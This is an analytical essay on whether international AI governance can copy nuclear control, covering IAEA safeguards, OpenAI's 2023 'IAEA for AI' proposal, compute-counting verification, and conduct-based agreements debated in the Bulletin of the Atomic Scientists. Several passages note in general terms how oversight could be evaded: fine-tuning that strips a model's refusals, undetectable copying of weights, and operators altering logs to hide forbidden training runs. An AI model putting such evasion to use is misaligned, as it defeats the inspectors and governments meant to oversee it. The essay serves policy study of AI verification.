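# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on international AI governance and nuclear analogies

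## The Bulletin and the system of nuclear control, 1945 to 2022

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit magazine, based in Chicago, about the dangers of nuclear weapons, climate change and what its editors call "disruptive technologies", which include artificial intelligence. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, started it in December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents global catastrophe. Since 2023 the magazine has also published debate about whether governments can control AI as they have controlled nuclear technology.

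### The magazine and its two voices

The Bulletin's own accounts of its founding differ a little. The *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2020) credits University of Chicago scientists, while *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, first among the founders. The older wording looks more exact. The magazine began as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, according to its publisher's *Journal overview*, and its first editor was Eugene Rabinowitch, a Manhattan Project scientist. *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin, 2025) counts Einstein and Oppenheimer more loosely among its early leaders, supporters and contributors.

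Rabinowitch expected the bomb to be only the first of many dangerous gifts from modern science, and later editors cited that remark to justify widening the magazine's range. Kennette Benedict, executive director from 2005, brought climate change and other technologies into the Clock in 2007, over the objections of some board members who thought she was diluting the message. When John Mecklin joined in 2011, the magazine had nuclear, climate and biosecurity beats. The biosecurity beat became "disruptive technologies", and Mecklin, who had been going to evening talks at an AI research institute since about 2006, saw the new name as a chance to cover AI. By the end of 2025 the Bulletin had launched a year-long AI project with significant funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Mecklin disclosed the grant himself, but it is still relevant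 to reading the magazine's recent AI coverage, particularly because the Bulletin's *December 2025* (2025) anniversary issue presented the magazine as an independent voice on the subject.

The Bulletin states its positions through its Science and Security Board, a panel of about 18 experts. Each January the Board sets the Clock and publishes a statement that explains the setting and recommends policies, including on AI. According to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* page, its members also represent the organisation in public and advise the editors. Rabinowitch set the Clock himself until he died in 1973. The board of directors then took over, and in 2008 it split into a governing board, which handles money and management, and the present panel, which handles the science. The panel sets the Clock by judgement, and Mecklin told Salon, in *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever.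 We can change that*, that the Clock is a metaphor and "not a scientific calculation".

The Bulletin's contract with contributors allows editors to check and revise a signed article but leaves the author responsible for its accuracy (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). An article attacking a proposed AI treaty therefore shows what its author thinks, and that the editors found it worth publishing. Board members also speak for themselves when they write signed articles. Benedict recruited nearly half of them to write after the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011.

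Mecklin was editor in chief from 2014 until he retired in 2026. The Bulletin named Sharon Weinberger as his successor in August 2026, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *I'm an optimist at heart*. She had been national security editor at the Wall Street Journal. Nearly everything the Bulletin published on AI governance between 2023 and mid-2026 therefore dates from Mecklin's tenure. Because the Board sets the Clock, a new editor does not by herself change the institution's position.

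### The plans of 1946

In their first year, the Bulletin's founders cared most about who should control atomic energy. The United Nations set up a commission on the question in January 1946, and the American government needed a proposal. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the task to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Acheson brought in consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The consultants included Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto and General Electric. They finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, on 16 March 1946.

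The consultants' problem was that a country wanting nuclear power needs much the same uranium, and many of the same plants, as a country wanting bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that many control proposals of the period began from this problem, now called dual-use. The consultants rejected a treaty that would ban the bomb and rely on inspectors to enforce it. They saw no prospect of security in a ban that rested only on "inspection and similar police-like methods" (quoted in HistoryCentral, *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*). If every nation ran its own plants, each would be close to having a weapon, and inspectors would have to guess at the intentions behind activities that looked legitimate.

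The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed taking dangerous nuclear activities away from nations altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that make bomb material, while nations and companies kept the safer uses, such as medical isotopes. This would make cheating much easier to spot, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also do research, because the consultants feared that a body which only policed others would know too little to recognise a new threat, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its history of the report. The consultants called their plan "a place to begin", a phrase Byrnes repeated in his foreword.

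In June 1946 the Bulletin printed an essay by Oppenheimer, "The International Control of Atomic Energy", on the thinking behind the plan. In 1947 it published a 1946 survey of what Americans thought about the bomb and who should control it, and it has since reprinted the survey.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations, and Baruch changed it before presenting it on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but added that punishment for violators should be certain and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterwards. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, paraphrases the Soviet complaint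 as intrusive inspections now in exchange for a "pinky promise" of American disarmament later. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

Baruch's amendments made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but the original report depended just as heavily on Soviet cooperation, and there is some evidence that Stalin would have turned down any version. In a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear grants at Longview Philanthropy, quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate who answered Baruch. Forty years after the negotiations, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This is one participant's late recollection, but if he was right, no redrafting would have saved the plan, since neither leader saw the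 bomb mainly as a shared danger.

### What replaced them

Today's system of nuclear control grew from a much smaller idea, "Atoms for Peace", which President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953. Under it, countries would share civilian nuclear technology through an international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It owns no mines and runs no power reactors. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, stresses that Eisenhower wanted to slow the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development respectable and draw attention away from its military side.

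The IAEA had little to enforce in its first decade. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the means to make nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed this, and their cooperation led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under this unequal bargain, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise not to pass weapons on and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. All parties to the treaty may have peaceful nuclear technology, which can include uranium enrichment plants.

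Safeguards begin with a declaration, in which the state gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The state keeps this list current.

Material accounting comes next, and it works like a stock-take in a warehouse. For each facility and period, the operator and the agency calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

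If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the gap between the recorded and measured amounts would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so the agency asks whether the gap is larger than error can explain, and whether it could hide enough material for a bomb, which the agency takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium. This check is strong in a small reactor, where staff can count fuel rods one by one, but weaker in a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent leaves 80 kilograms in doubt, enough for ten bombs.

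That is one reason why the agency does not rely on the accounting records. Inspectors visit, count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. They originally looked mainly at what the state had declared. The weakness of this approach became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, including to places where they suspect undeclared work. States can decline it, although about 140 had it in force when Robichaud wrote in Asterisk.

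If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can declare the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. The agency itself has almost no power to punish states, and only the Council can order sanctions or authorise force. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five weapon states, still hold the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

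In North Korea's case, detection worked well, on very slight physical evidence, but the political response failed. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the site and concluded that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board referred the case to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty, and thirteen years later North Korea tested a bomb.

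Even so, the wider record is better than almost anyone forecast in the 1960s. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and after India's test in 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea joined the list. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. It is hard to say how much of this to credit to the IAEA. Robichaud gives a large share of the credit to American and Soviet protection for allies who went without the bomb, export controls that supplier countries tightened after the Indian test, the threat of sanctions or air strikes, and a growing norm that respectable states do not build these weapons. Most countries that could have built a bomb decided against it. Inspectors could reassure them that their neighbours had decided the same way, which is valuable but different from stopping a government that is set on having one. Anyone who proposes to copy the IAEA for another technology has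 to ask which of these other supports the new agency would have.

### Limiting who has it, and limiting what rivals do

The enforceable parts of the NPT system all concern nonproliferation, which limits who has the technology, whereas arms control limits what rivals do with weapons they already have. The two need different kinds of verification. Washington and Moscow, rather than the IAEA, counted each other's warheads, using satellites and later also inspections of each other's bases, under treaties that began with the SALT agreements of 1972. The last of these treaties, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026.

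Arms control has a weaker record in limiting the growth of existing arsenals, which specialists call "vertical" proliferation, than in limiting the spread of weapons to new countries, or "horizontal" proliferation. According to Robichaud in Asterisk, the two superpowers still had some 57,000 warheads between them when the Cold War ended. Some of the deepest cuts then came without any treaty. Mecklin told Salon that American and Russian leaders took thousands of weapons out of service in 1991 and 1992 just by agreeing to do so.

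People who use nuclear history in arguments about AI often fail to distinguish limits on the spread of a technology from limits on a race between rivals. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, draws on both the Baruch Plan and SALT, taking from the first that states resist giving up sovereignty and from the second that bitter rivals can still strike deals. Both lessons seem fair, but they apply to different problems. An agency that checks whether a hundred countries are staying out of a technology would do little about a race between the two countries that lead in it. Mecklin, speaking for himself in the same interview, described the United States and China as being in such a race over AI.

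### What kind of thing an AI model is

Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. For the most capable models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months in large data centres. This processing power is usually called compute. Robichaud, writing when the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, thought compute was AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium or plutonium, because it is scarce and housed in installations that outsiders can find and watch. He added that it is hard to tell from outside whether the chips are doing something harmful.

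Training sets a model's weights, which are numbers stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, and running one copy takes far less compute than training did. The analogy with plutonium breaks down here because material accounting works only if material taken from a stockpile is then missing from it. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory check would show nothing missing.

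Weights are also easy to change. Someone who has them can train the model a little further, at a small fraction of the original cost, to add new skills or remove the refusals its developer built in. Some companies keep their weights secret and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and the company cannot recall the copies afterward.

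## 2023: the proposal for an "IAEA for AI" and Ian Stewart's objections

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months the company's leaders were asking governments to plan for much more powerful systems. On 22 May 2023 three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international agency for AI similar to the IAEA. On 9 June the Bulletin published a reply by Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute. Stewart, who was not speaking for the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, thought the IAEA was a poor model.

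### What OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General proposed

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short blog post, three of OpenAI's founders discussed AI systems far more capable than any that existed at the time. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that the danger was too great for governments to react only after something went wrong.

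Under their plan, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely developers deployed their systems and set levels of security. The founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this practical. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and individual countries could then implement it.

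Systems below the threshold would not need licences or audits. That exemption would have covered the products OpenAI was then selling, whose risks the founders compared to those of other internet technologies. They also wanted individual countries, not the agency, to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

The case for such an agency does not depend on AI being much like a bomb. Developers who suspect their rivals of cutting corners on safety have a reason to cut corners too. A trusted inspector could assure each of them that the others were meeting the same minimum standard, much as IAEA inspectors reassure neighbouring countries. Miles Brundage, whom OpenAI thanked in its 2023 post, later made this argument in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He suggests auditing everyone with very large amounts of computing power against a few basic rules, so that nobody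 feels forced to abandon caution.

OpenAI's proposed agency would, in one respect, have had more authority to inspect than the IAEA has ever had. The NPT does not require its five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. OpenAI's agency would have inspected the most advanced projects first, so the leading countries would have had to open their own laboratories. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 was closer to this arrangement, but governments never adopted it.

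UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea on 12 June in much vaguer terms, saying he would be favourable to an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He liked that the IAEA had expertise and some regulatory powers, Lederer (2023) reported in *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a 'monster' of hate and lies*. He was launching principles for a code of conduct against online hate and lies that day, so his worries about AI were broader than OpenAI's. Next, he planned an advisory board to prepare options for the UN. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was still holding up the IAEA as an example two years later, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

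Earlier in May 2023, Altman had separately asked Congress for a new American agency to license the development of large AI models, as Quartz reported. A later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compared this agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear power plants in the United States. The two ideas are easy to confuse, partly because Altman also cited the IAEA in his Senate testimony, as Röhrlich notes. A national regulator can refuse a licence or shut down a plant under its country's law, whereas the IAEA can do neither and deals with governments that have agreed to let it in. Stewart's objections concern the international proposal, so a government could accept all of them and still license AI companies at home.

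### Stewart's objections

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepted that AI might, like nuclear weapons, have the potential to destroy the world. But while anyone can describe how a nuclear war would cause such destruction, he thought nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to a catastrophe on that scale. Many people imagined an AI taking over weapons systems, but he did not think this scenario was enough to establish one. He added that states had developed nuclear safeguards in response to an urgent threat, and that they would need to agree on what threat AI posed before they acted together against it.

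Nuclear history supports only part of this. The United States and the Soviet Union knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima but still failed to agree on controls in 1946. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop proliferation, and notes that several people involved in the early nuclear order doubted that anyone could stop it. Access to civilian nuclear technology also gave states a practical reason to accept safeguards. Shared fear helped, but it was not enough and may not have been the main factor.

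Governments' views have also shifted since Stewart wrote. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, recalls that the countries at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 recognised the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm". Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds remarkable agreement among the key states that the most capable models could threaten national security, though he concedes that scientists still disagree about how dangerous the coming generations of models will be.

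Stewart next stressed the dominant role of private enterprise in AI, according to the summary of his article in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*. When governments designed the IAEA in the 1950s, the riskiest nuclear technology was mostly in state hands. The difference is real, but this seems the weakest of his objections, because private companies run nuclear power stations too, and their governments require them to admit inspectors. Belfield reckons that an AI regime would need to watch only five to ten very large companies. The harder problem is that a government might not impose rules on firms it regards as national champions, and that problem would exist even if the state owned them.

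He also argued that AI is intangible, which makes it difficult to safeguard the way inspectors safeguard nuclear material. Two other security researchers, Afina and Lewis (2023), made this point in more detail later that month in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the British think tank Chatham House. They explained that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which give off measurable signatures, so inspectors can discover secret work from tiny traces. They wrote that AI is software with uses across society, and that the spread of open-source models makes it even harder to contain.

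Afina and Lewis differ from Stewart mainly in what they would do instead. Stewart wanted researchers to identify the specific ways AI might threaten humanity's existence, and governments to design controls afterwards. Afina and Lewis thought talk of extinction was distracting from harms that AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They proposed releasing AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments, much as the US Food and Drug Administration handles new medicines. Internationally, they preferred a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence and has no inspectors.

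Stewart wanted evidence about the routes to disaster first, which is sensible up to a point because the route determines what an inspector should look for. An inspector should check the developer's security if the main danger is that criminals steal a model, but watch the data centre if it is a reckless new training run. But researchers can hardly find these routes without examining the most advanced models, and Belfield notes that governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it. Independent testing, which was part of OpenAI's proposal, is one way to gather this evidence.

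### What an inspector could count

The usual reply to the intangibility objection is that training a model takes a great deal of equipment, even if the result may be only a file. Belfield makes this reply directly to the 2023 critics and suggests that inspectors could monitor a training run much as they monitor the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Whether this works depends on what inspectors learn from counting equipment.

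For uranium they learn a lot. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, as roughly enough for one bomb when it is in highly enriched uranium. The 2026 Clock statement by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at more than 400 kilograms. An inspector who knows the weight and the enrichment can do the rest on paper:

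400 kg × 0.60 = 240 kg of uranium-235

240 kg ÷ 25 kg = 9.6

So Iran had enough material for nearly ten bombs, or between ten and eleven using the IAEA's more exact figure of 440.9 kilograms for the stock. This estimate shows how much material the world should worry about, but not that Iran intended to build a weapon.

The closest equivalent for AI is the total number of calculations that go into training a model:

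training compute = number of chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

In his September 2024 paper, Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> calculations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. An H100, a widely used AI chip of that time, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. If developers get 40 per cent of that speed in practice, a 100-day run needs about 29,000 chips to reach the threshold. That is too many to hide in a basement, and an inspector could count them.

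Checking whether a country has declared all its AI chips might even be easier than checking whether it has declared all its nuclear equipment. Belfield reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use nuclear items under export control, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. An agency could give each chip an identity number, track it from the factory and compare sales with what data centres declare. But chips are not radioactive and leave no traces for a laboratory to find. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, lists this among the limits of comparing chips with uranium.

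The larger difficulty is that the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations is a regulator's rough guess at where danger might begin, while the figure of 25 kilograms is tied to the physics of a bomb, which does not change. Every improvement in training methods lets a developer get the same ability from fewer calculations. Belfield accepts that large improvements of this kind would weaken his scheme, as would ways to spread training across many sites.

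A chip count also doesn't show what the chips were doing, which could be training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to chips at random and check whether they reply on time. A late reply suggests that the chip is busy, perhaps with an undeclared training run, but doesn't show what the work is. To learn more, inspectors would have to test the model itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies a problem with this that the IAEA has never faced. Judging what an advanced AI can do may take an examiner of comparable ability, whereas an inspector can measure uranium without being as capable as the people who enriched it.

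Counting therefore answers part of Stewart's objection. Inspectors could use it to find and follow the largest training runs, which OpenAI wanted its proposed agency to inspect. It would help much less after training, when copies of the weights could spread.

### Iran, North Korea and the limits of inspection

The critics of 2023 disagreed about whether the IAEA itself had worked. Afina and Lewis called its safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and credited the agency with helping to reverse most of the violations it found, including Iran's "thus far". Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued in the same month that the model had already failed.

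Iran's record since then offers evidence for both sides. Wasil recounts the earlier part. After whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, IAEA inspectors investigated and found Iran in breach of the NPT. The agency reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. Under a deal that took effect in 2016 after years of negotiation, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, which badly weakened the deal. Until then, the inspectors had done what the model requires of them.

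In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

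Inspectors have also not verified Iran's uranium stock since the bombing, although IAEA guidelines call for a check on such material every month, Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. Iran says it will not discuss a return to inspections while it faces American threats of further attack. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments complained to the IAEA's board in November 2026 that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that lets inspectors vouch for material between visits. The Bulletin has tried to fill the gap with satellite pictures. One picture, in a newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), shows a truck with 18 containers at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan four days before the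 strikes, and the analysis concludes that Iran may have moved its entire stock of highly enriched uranium there.

A gap like this would do more damage in an AI regime. If inspectors regain access to Iran's uranium, they can weigh it and work out how much, if any, is missing. Inspectors who returned to a data centre after six months could find every chip in place even if the operator had trained a forbidden model and sent copies abroad in the meantime. They would have to rely on logs, which the operator might have altered.

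North Korea went unpunished for its false declaration in 1992, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. Outside estimates now usually give it several dozen warheads. Afina and Lewis name it as the only country where the IAEA found a violation and did not help to reverse it.

In both countries the inspectors found the violation, and the response depended on governments. Watson's verdict is therefore too harsh on the agency, but an agency modeled on it would still depend on governments to act on its findings. Wasil's study of the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons reaches a similar conclusion. When the chemical weapons agency found Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the Security Council. An AI agency that relied on the Council would find enforcement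 even harder, since the United States and China lead in AI and each has a veto.

Wasil still thinks inspection is worth having, because an agreement need not last forever. He imagines one that holds for 10, 30 or 50 years while a joint international laboratory works out how to build advanced AI safely. The value of such an agreement would depend partly on how much warning inspectors could give. The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy if Iran broke the rules. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI could be months, but might be hours or even seconds for some important changes.

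## 2024: Klyman and Piliero's case for limiting conduct rather than technology

On 9 September 2024, fifteen months after Stewart's reply to OpenAI, the Bulletin published another outside article on the nuclear comparison, Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). They shared Stewart's doubts about copying nuclear institutions but offered a fuller proposal. They thought governments had little hope of stopping AI from spreading and should mainly try to agree on which uses of it to ban. They drew mostly on non-nuclear agreements, covering ships, spacecraft, hacking and germs.

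### Where the two technologies differ

Klyman and Piliero found one similarity that makes both AI and nuclear technology easier to control. Both need scarce physical inputs, which for AI are chips. They put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds, and accepted that this gives governments some say over who trains the best models.

They thought the important similarities ended there. A nuclear power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel, so they saw a hard line between peaceful and military use. AI has no such line, because the same system that helps scientists design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a company's emails could write disinformation.

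This seems right about AI but overstates how clearly civilian nuclear technology is separated from military uses. France separates plutonium commercially to make new reactor fuel, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it to bomb grade. That is why the Acheson-Lilienthal report recommended taking such plants out of national hands. Much of the line that Klyman and Piliero admire exists because countries agreed to buy fuel from abroad and do without the riskier plants. Governments might be able to draw a line for AI too. According to Hatz, a study of the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles concluded that inspectors would need technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones.

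AI also spreads more easily than nuclear technology. Moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border tends to attract attention, whereas copies of an open-weight model spread freely. Klyman and Piliero add that a little further training, called fine-tuning, can cheaply remove a model's refusals, so even companies that keep their models closed can offer few assurances. That conclusion is probably too strong, because a company can refuse to fine-tune its model for a suspicious customer, and an outsider would have to steal the weights to fine-tune it without the company's help.

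Like Stewart, Klyman and Piliero stressed that private companies dominate AI development. Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built two, and governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent and know-how that AI requires.

### How quickly others catch up

Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models "just one generation behind the cutting edge" were free to download. Restricting who can train the best models achieves little if everyone can soon get something nearly as good.

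The claim has held up well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the date on which each major open-weight model came out and looked back to the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a combined index of tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released shortly before Klyman and Piliero's article, was 71 days behind. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and it was still the best open-weight model on 3 December:

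64 days at release + 29 days since = 93 days

Kimi had matched Claude Fable 5.1, but the leading closed model was by then Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap was about one generation. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found a similar average gap of four months for early 2026.

Both measures concern general ability, which may not track the most dangerous skills. Raschka also notes that companies may have had stronger models in private. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) opened their Bulletin article, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, with this decision. Holding a model back gives defenders time to repair their software, but probably only months rather than years if open-weight developers keep up their pace.

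Export controls might not lengthen it. Controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, also in the Bulletin. This supports Klyman and Piliero's view that governments have a better chance of controlling chips than finished models.

### The precedents and how well states kept them

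Klyman and Piliero's list includes only one nuclear device, the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They say the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing it made sense because a rogue Soviet officer with a usable warhead was a danger to Americans too. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wanted an equivalent for AI, a safety technology "that you would want your competitors to use".

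One candidate would be a method that makes a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. But Klyman and Piliero's account of how cheaply people remove such safeguards implies that nobody had one in 2024. Sharing it could also be difficult. Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, as summarised by Hatz, found that sharing complex safety technologies requires close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. And unlike a lock on a warhead, which does not make the weapon more powerful, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably could also make it more useful to a rival's army.

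Their second precedent is a pledge that Presidents Obama and Xi made in September 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking, though neither country gave up its ability to hack. Klyman and Piliero wanted a similar statement limiting the use of AI in influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. The pledge's record is discouraging, because although security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, the decline had begun before the pledge. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it, and prosecutors had charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies. China denied such accusations, and a government could deny an influence operation just as easily.

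The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 worked much better. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, give notice of dangerous manoeuvres and not simulate attacks, and their officers met regularly to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. Klyman and Piliero like the agreement because it restrains behaviour, so new technology does not make it obsolete. They suggest that countries could similarly notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

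Incidents look like a better fit than training runs. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Both governments would want a quick explanation, and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents the same month. Notice of training runs is harder to rely on. A training run happens inside a building, so other governments can't observe it directly, as a captain can see a ship coming too close, and a government could keep one secret by saying nothing.

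The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or building military bases on the Moon. As far as anyone knows, states have complied, although they had little reason to violate it, because missiles on the ground served the same purpose. In 2024, however, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

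Klyman and Piliero were at least as interested in another rule of the treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. If the same rule applied to AI, a government would have a reason to supervise its developers before they caused a disaster abroad. States have occasionally paid for space accidents. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had asked for. Everyone knew whose satellite it was, but it would be much harder to assign blame for an open-weight model that a company released in one country, a stranger modified in another and a criminal used in a third.

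Their last precedent comes from biology. They want companies to assess the risks of advanced models in secure facilities before deployment, as scientists do before experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. They also suggest that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 could be a model for international control, though they acknowledge that it has no agency for inspections and enforcement.

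Because the convention had no inspectors, the Soviet Union could sign it and then secretly run an enormous biological weapons programme, partly inside institutes that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Risk assessments within one country are more promising, because a national regulator can enter a laboratory and shut it down.

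These records suggest that limits on conduct work best when the injured side can see a breach and respond to it, as does the history of nuclear testing. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. That summer the two sides instead banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, which they could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground for decades. Klyman and Piliero's approach therefore still faces the problem of verification. Because lies are harder to count than chips, it may make that problem worse for influence operations.

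Conduct rules also bind only those who agree to them, which leaves out criminals with a downloaded model. They are more useful where the danger comes from governments. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in the Bulletin article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. A limit on training new models would not remove that danger, but a rule about how governments use AI in nuclear decisions might reduce it, even if a rival could not easily check compliance.

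### Abandoning the nuclear framework

In June 2025, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn went further than Klyman and Piliero in an AI Frontiers article against basing AI governance on nuclear non-proliferation. They described the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. They argued that chips meet it only partly and temporarily, because smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own.

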